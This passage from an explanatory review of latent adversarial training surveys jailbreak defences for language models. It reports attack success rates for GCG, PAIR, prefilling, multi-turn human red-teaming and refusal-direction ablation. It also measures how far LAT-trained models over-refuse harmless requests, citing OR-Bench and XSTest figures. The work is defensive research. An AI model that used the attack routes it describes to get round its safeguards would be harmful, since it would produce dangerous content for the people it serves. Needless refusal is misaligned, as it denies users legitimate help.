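$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ define a few directions in the activation. The correction replaces the activation's components along those directions with a learned function of $h$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With 64 directions, the number of trainable parameters is 0.0066% of Llama-3.1-8B's parameter count.

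The correction's effectiveness depends heavily on its size and position. On Llama, GCG flipped the classifier's answer in 94% of cases when the correction had 4 directions, 56% with 32, and 15% with 64. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. This is because attention in later layers carries the effects of a perturbation from uncorrected tokens to the last one. Corrections near the output also worked badly.

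In the inner loop, the method searches for perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate, then applies them to the full model. It makes the surrogate by removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. To choose which neurons to keep, it scores each one by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summing the absolute values over a sample of clean text. A neuron scores highly if it is active and changes in its activation strongly affect the loss.

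On film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, removing 25% of the neurons cut computation by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing 50% raised it to 89%, and removing a random 25% instead raised it to 95%. These failures make sense because the full model learns nothing from a perturbation that works only on the surrogate, so training becomes much like training on noise.

The table compares full LAT with the combined method on film reviews. Attack success here is the share of correctly classified reviews that GCG gets the model to misclassify. It doesn't measure jailbreaks.

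| Model | GCG success, no defence | Full LAT | Combined method | Reduction in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average reduction is 29.6%, but the surrogate may not account for all of it. The published compute figure for Llama matches the paper's formula only if the surrogate kept all its neurons. On Qwen, the combined method perturbed layer 18 while full LAT perturbed layer 8, and perturbing a later layer shortens the backward passes with any method.

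Measured time fell by 32% on Pythia but only 13% on Qwen. The memory savings are the stronger argument, since peak use on Qwen dropped from 56 to 15 gigabytes, which could let a run fit on an affordable GPU. These savings are relative to LAT that updates every weight, so a developer who already uses LoRA would save less.

The combined method doesn't lose robustness on every task. On spam detection with Pythia, GCG succeeded against it 8% of the time, compared with 29% for full LAT. All of these tests used classifiers, and each attack figure comes from about 100 examples. It is unknown whether the method would protect a chat model against jailbreaks. For now, LoRA with a few updates per attack is the better-tested way to save compute on chat models.

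### How large the models have been

Published LAT experiments have used small models. The largest in the studies described here have about 9 billion parameters. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues released have 7 or 8 billion, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) used Llama-2-7B. Searches found no LAT experiments on language models above 10 billion parameters, and no statement from an AI laboratory that it had used LAT in a model it released. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper mentions LAT but doesn't report using it in a released model.

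Companies rarely publish complete training recipes, so their silence about LAT is weak evidence about whether they use it. Outside researchers can't run LAT on models they can only reach through an interface, because the method needs activations and gradients. They could run it on larger open-weight models, and a lack of compute probably isn't what stops them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each experiment on a single GPU, except those involving R2D2, and every training run finished in under 12 hours. A model with 70 billion parameters would need roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token as one with 8 billion, and several GPUs to hold it, which a large laboratory could easily provide.

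Larger models might be easier or harder to train this way. They may separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly, which would make the benign loss easier to reduce, or they may have more ways of producing a harmful answer than four perturbed layers and a few thousand requests can cover. A developer working above 10 billion parameters should treat the published settings as starting points and expect to repeat the search for a budget.

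## Training a model to resist jailbreaks

The main evidence that LAT helps against jailbreaks comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested it on two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They always added LAT to a combination of refusal training and embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the word vectors. On Llama-2, they also tested that combination without LAT, and the embedding-space training accounted for most of the improvement.

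### The main experiment

On Llama-2, they compared four kinds of training:

- refusal training
- R2D2, which trains on token strings that GCG finds
- refusal training with perturbed word vectors
- refusal training with perturbed word vectors and LAT

They trained on the data described earlier and measured general performance with MMLU, MT-Bench (open-ended questions that a language model marks out of 10) and the share of harmless requests that the model complied with. They then ran six attacks and graded the answers with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o as the grader. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

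| Llama-2-7B-chat | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | With perturbed word vectors | With word vectors and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.4% | 45.6% | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| MT-Bench | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Direct requests | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
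| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Many-shot | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Training passes, relative to refusal training | – | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

Refusal training alone didn't help much. GCG's success rate apparently rose from 16.8% to 21.0%, but the second figure has a standard error of 10 points, so the increase may be chance. R2D2 did very well against GCG, as expected, since it trains on GCG's output. Refusal training combined with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every measure except AutoPrompt, using a small fraction of the compute.

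On Llama-3, Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training with the full combination, but left out R2D2 and the version that perturbs only word vectors. As the earlier comparison of targeted and untargeted adversaries showed, the full combination roughly halved the success rate of prefilling attacks relative to refusal training, and lowered MMLU accuracy by two to three points.

The researchers found the Llama-3 model relatively difficult but not impossible to jailbreak by hand. One prompt that worked presented the request as a question about history.

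### How much LAT adds to embedding-space training

After refusal training, Llama-2's average attack success rate across the six attacks was 11.2%. Perturbing the word vectors lowered this to 1.7%, and adding LAT lowered it to 1.1%. Perturbing the word vectors therefore accounts for about 94% of the improvement over refusal training. The differences LAT made against PAIR and prefilling are smaller than their standard errors. LAT's clearest effect in this table is a drop in MT-Bench score from 6.2 to 5.9.

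LAT looks better when a different grader marks the same attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the grading with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, which counted many more answers as harmful. These are the averages over the six attacks:

| Llama-2-7B-chat | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2% | 43.0% |
| Refusal training | 11.2% | 30.4% |
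| R2D2 | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| With perturbed word vectors | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| With word vectors and LAT | 1.1% | 3.6% |

On HarmBench, LAT halved the jailbreak success rate that remained after embedding-space training. Most of the reduction came from two attacks, PAIR, whose success rate fell from 17.7% to 5.0%, and GCG, whose success rate fell from 8.0% to 1.8%. Both differences are several times their standard errors.

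The methods ranked in the same order under both graders, but the measured success rates differed, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it. PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3 8.9% of the time according to StrongREJECT and 54.0% according to HarmBench. With LAT, the rates were 3.3% and 9.3%.

How much of the improvement is credited to perturbing word vectors and how much to LAT also depends on the order in which Sheshadri and colleagues added them, because whichever comes second has less left to fix. They didn't publish a run with LAT but without perturbed word vectors, which might have done nearly as well as the combination. They also have no run on Llama-3 with only perturbed word vectors, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on that model comes from LAT.

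### Later comparisons with embedding-space training

Most later studies use the version of embedding-space training that Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues described in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). It takes ten gradient steps per attack and caps the change to each token's vector at 5% to 10% of the average word vector's length. By their count, training needed 299 times less computation than R2D2. They tested it on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that robustness to perturbed word vectors carried over to attacks made of real text.

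To push the model away from harmful answers, Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT uses a $\log(1-P)$ loss. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this loss but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, so they used the plain log-probability instead, with a cut-off to keep training from lowering it too far. Since the $\log(1-P)$ loss worked for Sheshadri and colleagues, its success probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

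Three later papers include both LAT and embedding-space training among their baselines:

- Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, used the first 40 suitable requests from HarmBench's test set. They tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and also trained their own with the public code.
- Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, used 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, and graded answers with StrongREJECT.
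- Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, used HarmBench.

The table gives attack success rates for PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, and GCG, which adds optimized tokens.

| Comparison | Model | PAIR, word vectors | PAIR, LAT | GCG, word vectors | GCG, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, StrongREJECT | Llama-2-7B | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
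| Sheshadri and colleagues, HarmBench grader | Llama-2-7B | 17.7% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Dékány and colleagues, released LAT model | Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Dékány and colleagues, own LAT run | Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Dékány and colleagues, own LAT run | Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Dékány and colleagues, own LAT run | Zephyr-7B | 55.0% | 85.0% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
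| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 13% | 15% | 4% | 9% |
| Le and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 26% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

LAT usually does better against PAIR, sometimes by a lot, but has no consistent advantage against GCG. In the two rows graded with StrongREJECT, the PAIR results are nearly tied, so the choice of grader may explain part of the disagreement.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the only experiment where nothing changes except whether deeper layers are perturbed. The other papers compare two training recipes with different losses and settings, so a developer can learn which recipe worked better on a given model, but not whether the deeper perturbations were the reason.

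Dékány and colleagues also show that LAT's results can be hard to reproduce. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to the released Llama-3 model, but on 67.5% of requests to the one they trained with the public code. When they trained Zephyr-7B with the KL loss, at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests. With the imitation loss that fell to 52.5%, but accuracy on an easy science exam dropped from 81% to 32%. They describe a steep trade-off that made LAT difficult to tune. A developer may do better with more tuning, but the published code may not give the published robustness on a new model.

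LAT has mostly been tested on models below 10 billion parameters. Their run on the larger Qwen2.5-14B went about as well as their run on Llama-3.

### Adding adversarial text

Real jailbreaks are text and often look nothing like the original request, so perturbations alone leave a gap in the training examples. Dékány and colleagues tried to fill it with MixAT, a method that combines rewritten text with perturbations. For about half the training batches, a language model first rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the inner loop then perturbs the word vectors of the rewritten request. The other batches use perturbed versions of the original requests.

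This moves the centre of the region being searched. A small perturbation can't get from a blunt request to a long persuasive one, but a search that starts at the persuasive version can explore what lies near it.

The table gives the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. The attacks include direct requests and jailbreaks written by people.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
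|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% |
| Perturbed word vectors only | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| LAT, own runs with KL loss | 97.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG text | 7.5% | 15% | 5% |

Neither the rewritten requests nor the perturbations work well alone, but combining them works much better. Applying the perturbations to the rewritten requests also works better than alternating between the two. When Dékány and colleagues alternated, at least one attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests to Llama-3, compared with 25% for MixAT. Generating all the attacks in advance against the original model raised the rate to 52.5%, presumably because the model soon stops being vulnerable to them.

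MixAT takes little more time than LAT. On Llama-3 with a single H200 GPU, LAT took 1 hour 25 minutes and MixAT 1 hour 40 minutes, while the version with GCG text took nearly 13 hours. But MixAT made Llama-3 much more reluctant to answer harmless requests, so part of its robustness may come from refusing more often in general. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the MixAT model answered 40%, compared with 64% for the released LAT model and 98% for the original model.

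The test used only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 points and small differences in the table mean little. The gap between MixAT and the older methods is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Dékány and colleagues perturbed only word vectors and didn't try combining LAT with the rewritten requests. That combination would be worth testing, given how much the rewriting helped.

### Training on a wider range of prompts

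Hu and colleagues think the main weakness of adversarial training for language models is the set of prompts it starts from. The inner loop searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but a few thousand prompts cover very little of what people might type. A model can therefore resist heavily optimized attacks and still comply when someone rephrases a request in the past tense.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can write a prompt that would plausibly come before a given answer. For each harmful answer, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful responses from the target model, for a total of 1,600. They then ran embedding-space training on these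 prompts. Strictly speaking, DAT isn't LAT, because it doesn't perturb deeper layers.

They also prove a bound. Let $M$ be the largest possible size of the loss under attack, and let $\tau$ measure how much the generated prompts differ in distribution from real ones. Then

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\tau,$$

where each $R$ is the average loss under attack on that kind of prompt. A better generator makes training a better guide to real use. As a guarantee this is weak, since nobody has measured $\tau$ for real harmful prompts. The loss is also made of logarithms with no cut-off, so $M$ could be enormous. And keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes their distribution in a way that the bound doesn't cover.

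The experiments are more informative. These are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion language model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed word vectors | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
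| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG text | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

The five attacks together succeeded on 36% of requests to the DAT model and 94% of requests to the LAT model, but nearly all of that gap comes from inpainting, which generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. Without inpainting, the combined success rate must be between 15% and 25% for LAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT. (The lower bound is the success rate of the best single attack, and the upper bound is the sum of the four attacks' rates.) So DAT may be only slightly better against attacks that neither method trained on.

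The 94% still matters because inpainting prompts are fluent text, and prompts generated against the original Llama-3 often worked on other models too, which suggests that they exploit something general. DAT's training requests came from HarmBench, so it also faced new requests at test time. LAT therefore appears to leave a large weakness that training on similar prompts can mostly fix, and nobody knows how many other such weaknesses there are.

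An ablation shows that the quality of the prompts matters more than their number. Training on the 16 least effective generated prompts for each harmful answer gave 39% robustness to inpainting, while the 16 most effective gave 78%. A single effective prompt gave 46%, more than the 16 least effective ones. The inner loop is still necessary, since best-of-N defeated the model trained without perturbations 88% of the time.

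### Training on personality statements

LAT can also work without any harmful prompts, which is surprising given how much varied ones help. Two papers from 2026, a short one by Le and colleagues in May and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* in July, replace the harmful requests with 66 statements from personality questionnaires. The papers share four authors and one method, latent personality alignment, so the second extends the first rather than independently confirming it.

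Le and colleagues trained the model to agree with 45 desirable statements, such as choosing words with care, and to disagree with 21 undesirable ones. The July paper instead uses 66 undesirable statements and trains the model only to disagree with them, after finding that desirable statements gave similar robustness but reduced general ability more.

On Llama-3, Le and colleagues reduced the success rate of GCG from 27% to 0%, of PAIR from 25% to 3%, and of TAP, another attack that rewrites requests, from 26% to 6%. Targeted LAT did about as well, but it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 75% to 46%, whereas personality statements lowered it only to 74%. Training took 5 to 10 minutes.

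The method barely helped Llama-2. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 40% to 34%, and that of TAP attacks from 21% to 20%. A version tuned harder for robustness reduced GCG's success rate to 16%, but answered fewer harmless requests. In the July paper, the method brought attack success close to zero on Qwen3-8B and reduced average attack success by 82% on Mistral-7B, which has had less safety training. The method can therefore help more than one model, but not reliably.

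The comparison with LAT may be unfair on both general ability and robustness. Le and colleagues report that Llama-2 answered only 13% of harmless requests after LAT and scored 1.9 on MT-Bench. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their own LAT model answered 96.2% and scored 5.9. The two groups used different tests of harmless requests, but that can't explain the MT-Bench gap, so something probably went wrong in the later run. In the July paper, the researchers stopped LAT once general ability began to fall, which made the model less robust than in the original work.

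The July paper also credits the personality method for never having seen HarmBench requests, whereas it says LAT trained on them. That would put the personality method at a real disadvantage, but it may not apply to the original LAT recipe, because Sheshadri and colleagues built their training requests from AdvBench examples.

It is unclear why disagreeing with a statement like "I insult people" should stop a model from explaining how to make drugs. The researchers suggest that good character and avoiding harm share some structure inside the model, so that protecting one protects the other. They haven't checked this by comparing the relevant directions in the activations.

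The May experiment gives some evidence that the model doesn't just learn to say no, and that what it disagrees with matters. When Le and colleagues flipped the answers, the model had to disagree with 45 statements instead of 21, yet TAP's success rate rose to 38%, which is worse than the original model's 26%.

For now, a developer who doesn't want to handle harmful text can try the method with little effort. The Llama-2 result is a good reason to test it carefully before dropping harmful examples altogether.

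### Steering the model while it runs

LAT changes a model's weights permanently. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares it with a defence that leaves the weights alone and edits the activations during use. The defence works on the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations, and it has three steps:

1. Run the same harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak prompt, and compare the features at the request's own tokens.
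2. Select the features that shift consistently when the jailbreak text is present.
3. While the model is in use, shift those features back by the average difference, multiplied by a chosen strength.

Once the developer has chosen the features and the strength, the edit just adds one constant vector to the activations at one layer, so running it takes almost no extra computation. The preparation used 2,020 pairs of prompts, drawn from five jailbreak templates, and no harmful answers. The researchers tested the defence on 13 attacks, including several that rewrite the request completely.

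LAT reached higher peak safety than steering on three of the four models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were about equally safe, but steering preserved much more of the model's usefulness. LAT had severely damaged that model's ability to follow instructions, and the researchers had used the same LAT settings for all four models. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how LAT performs untuned than of the best it can do. However, LAT had about twice as much training data as steering.

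Developers can adjust the strength of steering at any time, whereas a LAT run produces one fixed model, but a LoRA adapter offers similar control. Dékány and colleagues multiplied the weights of their trained adapters by a constant between 0 and 1.5. Larger values made the models more robust and less useful, and for MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of ability. They tried this with MixAT and embedding-space training but not with LAT. A developer whose LAT model refuses too much could still try scaling down the adapter before retraining.

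## Checking whether the resistance is real

A low attack success rate in an automated test is not enough to show that a model resists attacks. The grader may have misjudged the answers, and human attackers may still succeed. The model may also be safe only because it refuses too many requests, or it may still be able to write harmful answers once someone disables its refusals.

### Human attackers over several turns

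Most jailbreak tests send the model one message, but people usually talk to a chatbot over several. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers at the data company Scale AI attack four defended models, all based on Llama-3-8B. (Red teamers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it.) One of the four models used LAT. The others used these defences:

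- RR, also called circuit breakers, which disrupts the model's activations when it starts on harmful content and often leaves it writing gibberish
- DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun
- CYGNET, a proprietary model that also uses circuit breakers

The red teamers worked through a chat interface, without access to the model's internals, and tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request. A second person tried if the first succeeded only partly, and a third if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful.

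| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Average minutes per human success | 13.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |

(CYGNET's automated result comes from its developers' own tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

Automated attacks made LAT look almost as strong as RR, but human attackers' success rate was 24 percentage points higher against LAT. The best single automated attack on the LAT model, PAIR, worked on only 5.8% of requests. A developer who relied on the automated attacks would have badly overestimated the model's resistance.

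Successful attacks on LAT took the longest, at an average of 17 minutes, but this is weak evidence of its strength. The average leaves out failed attempts, the time limit cuts off slow ones, and the mix of red teamers varied between models. RR resisted far more attacks than LAT did, yet successful attacks on RR took less time. A 17-minute delay would also do little to stop someone who wants one particular answer.

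The table doesn't include human attacks on an undefended model, so it shows that people can break the LAT model but not how much LAT helps. LAT would have helped somewhat if the same people had succeeded against ordinary Llama-3 on 95% of requests, but would have done almost nothing if they had succeeded on 76%. Several red teamers found the LAT model harder to break than most models they had worked on, while one thought it only marginally harder than ordinary Llama-3.

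The study also does not separate the effects of multiple turns and human ingenuity. The automated attacks had a single turn and ran with default settings, though two of them could use the model's gradients. About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one turn, which suggests that the extra turns helped, but some of those attackers might have succeeded with one.

LAT may do worse in conversation because the recipes described so far train on single requests, and the adversary searches only near the activations that those requests produce. After several exchanges, the activations also depend on the earlier messages, which may put them well outside the region that training covered. Li and colleagues make a similar point about refusal training in general, which often uses short, single-turn conversations. Adding longer conversations to the training data would be an obvious thing to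 try.

Automated multi-turn attacks now make it easier to test the undefended model too. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used one such attack, Crescendo, on RR and the original Llama-3-8B, with ten harmful objectives. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on RR, only slightly less often than on the original model. In earlier tests, single-turn attacks succeeded against RR 3.8% of the time on average. So most of RR's advantage disappeared in multi-turn conversations, and the same could be true of LAT.

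Two studies from 2026 found that other defences have trouble with conversations as well:

- *MT-JailBench* (2026) tested an attack called CrescendoX on Llama-3-70B with three different defences. It succeeded at least 79.1% of the time against each.
- *D-Judge* (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. The best guard model, a separate model that screens conversations for harmful content, reduced this to 40.4%. The paper's own defence rewrites the model's answers so that an automated attacker gets less useful feedback. It held the most successful of the five attacks to 17.0%, but a human attacker doesn't depend on that kind of feedback and might do better.

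None of these figures is for a LAT model, so the 2024 study is still the most direct evidence. A developer can get figures for one by running the same multi-turn attack, with the same limit on turns, against the original model, a version with refusal training alone, and the LAT version. Human attackers are far more expensive, but even a few dozen requests would be informative if the same people attacked all three versions.

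### Refusing harmless requests

Scale AI's red teamers also noticed that the LAT model sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one. They then found it hard to get the model to cooperate again. One red teamer wrote that they wouldn't want to use any of the defended models. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without an over-refusal rate.

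Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These are the shares that each model refused:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 38.4% | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 29.9% | 16.7% | 3.6% |
| Deep-Refusal | 32.3% | 18.1% | 3.9% |
| DAT | 27.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
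| Target-free | 19.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% |

Targeted LAT made all three models refuse almost four times as many harmless requests, and it had the highest over-refusal rate of the five methods on every model. The training data included 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench that were not in the test set. If every method used them, training on such requests didn't prevent the problem.

LAT offered a much better trade-off on Mistral than on Llama. On Mistral, it lowered the average StrongREJECT score over seven attacks by 38 points and raised over-refusal by 3.5 points. On Llama, it lowered the score by only 9 points and raised over-refusal by 28 points. Llama was already fairly cautious, so it had less robustness to gain, and perhaps it was already close to refusing more of the borderline requests.

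These results look very different from the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for their Llama-3 LAT model. They tested it on requests written by GPT-4, which may be much easier to recognise as harmless than those in OR-Bench. They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an evasive answer without one of those phrases would have counted as compliance. Differences in training may also explain some of the gap, but a developer shouldn't rely only on its own test of harmless requests.

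Over-refusal rates from different studies aren't comparable either, even when the studies use the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that the original Mistral-7B refused 1.2% of OR-Bench requests, while Yi and colleagues found that the same version refused 22.5%. Yi and colleagues used a sample of 130 requests and had a language model sort the answers, counting indirect refusals as well as direct ones. The meaningful measure is how much the rate rises within one study, with the same requests and grader throughout.

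### Correcting over-refusal after training

Yi and colleagues' method, LATPC, combines a form of LAT with a correction applied while the model is in use. The training removes refusal-related activity from the model's activations, but only in the 30% of dimensions where harmful and harmless requests differ most consistently. The model learns to refuse harmful requests despite this removal.

Yi and colleagues plotted Llama-3's activations before and after this training. Before it, the activations for borderline requests were mostly grouped with those for plainly harmless ones. Afterwards, they lay between those for harmless and harmful requests, which would explain why the model refused more borderline requests. The correction, post-aware calibration, is meant to move these activations back.

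It relies on the linear classifiers described earlier, which estimate at each layer the probability $p$ that a request is borderline rather than plainly harmless:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation. If $p(h)$ is above a chosen threshold $p_0$, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \frac{\sigma^{-1}(p_0) - w \cdot h - b}{\|w\|} \cdot \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

This is the smallest shift that brings the probability down to $p_0$. For example, suppose $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (2, -1)$. The classifier's score is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. With a threshold of $p_0 = 0.01$, the score has to fall to about −4.6. Since $w$ has length 5, the activation must move about 1.32 in the direction opposite to $w$, to about $(1.21, -2.06)$.

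The next table shows over-refusal and the success rate of the Adaptive Attack, an automated search for effective prompts, with and without calibration.

| Measure | Model | Original | Trained, no calibration | Trained and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| | Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| | Gemma-7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |
| Attack success | Llama-3-8B | 91.8% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
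| | Mistral-7B | 94.3% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| | Gemma-7B | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Calibration undid 38% to 63% of the increase in over-refusal, and general ability changed by about a point at most. However, all three models still refused at least twice as many harmless requests as before training.

The Llama figure is uncertain because Yi and colleagues give 36.2% in this experiment but 26.2% in their main comparison. Their stated reduction of 16.1 points fits the higher figure. Both figures are better than the 44.6% they measured for targeted LAT, but only 26.2% is better than the 29.2% they measured for ReFAT.

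Calibration made attacks easier on Mistral, but on Llama it cut the attack's success rate by 54 percentage points. We might expect the Mistral result, because calibration moves activations toward those of harmless requests. Yi and colleagues attribute it to Mistral's weaker safety training and greater sensitivity to changes in its activations. They don't explain how calibration reduced the attack's success on Llama.

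The threshold is close to zero, so the shift applies to every request except those the classifier is almost certain are harmless. It probably applies to many harmful requests, so anyone who adds calibration to a LAT model should repeat the jailbreak tests with the calibration switched on.

### Removed or only suppressed

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind harmful behaviour instead of just hiding it. They concluded that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. One reason for doubt is that human red teamers got harmful answers from the LAT model on 181 of the 240 requests, so the model must still have been able to write them.

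In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues compared the internal representations of refusal in the original Llama-2-7B-chat, a version trained with embedding-space adversarial training, and a version trained with LAT. The LAT adversary was untargeted and perturbed only layer 4, so the results may not carry over to targeted LAT at several layers.

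They tested how easily they could disable each model's refusals:

1. They computed the model's refusal direction $r$, with length 1, from its activations at the last token in layer 14 on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions.
2. They removed this direction from every activation $x$, at all layers and token positions, by replacing $x$ with $x - (r \cdot x)\,r$.
3. They gave the altered model 520 harmful requests and counted how many it refused.

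For instance, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 5)$, the component of $x$ along $r$ is 7. Removing it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $r$.

They also paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one and took the difference between the model's activations on the two. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

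| Share of variation | Original | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Second direction | 5% | 5% | 20% |

Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, which would make it harder to remove. Instead, two directions accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the LAT model, compared with about half in the other two models.

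Whether this made the LAT model easier to attack depends on which refusal direction the attacker removes. The table gives refusal rates after removal, so higher is better.

| Direction removed | Original | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model's | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The LAT model's | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

The LAT model refused least often when each model had its own refusal direction removed, but most often when all three had the same direction removed. Both results occurred because removing the LAT model's direction was the strongest attack on every model. The model with embedding-space training looks robust in the first row mainly because removing its own direction was a weak attack. Its refusal rate fell from 38.1% to 24.0% when the original model's direction was removed instead.

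An attacker who has a model's weights can try any of these directions, so the worst result for each model is the fairest comparison. LAT does best by that measure, at 16.9%, but it leads embedding-space training by only 3.3 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Abbas and colleagues also call the improvement inconclusive.

More importantly, removing a single direction left all three models refusing fewer than 17% of harmful requests in the worst case. If LAT had removed the ability to write harmful answers, a model that no longer refused would still give useless answers. The refusal rates alone can't rule this out, because they don't measure whether the answers are useful. But together with the human attacks, they suggest that LAT mostly suppresses this ability rather than removing it. Unlearned models also easily relearn what they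 lost, which is further evidence of suppression.

Suppression may be all that refusal training can reasonably aim for. A chatbot that can discuss the history of explosives or explain how a virus spreads needs much of the knowledge that a harmful answer would use. Suppression is also less of a problem when users can reach the model only through a company's interface, where they can't edit activations. A developer who plans to publish the weights should assume that someone will disable the refusals, and should test what the model writes without them.

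### When the grader is wrong

StrongREJECT is designed not to count failed attacks as successes, but Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that sometimes most of the successes it counted were false positives. They therefore warn that the true attack success rates may be lower than reported.

False positives distort the results most when attacks rarely succeed. Let $r$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

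$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r).$$

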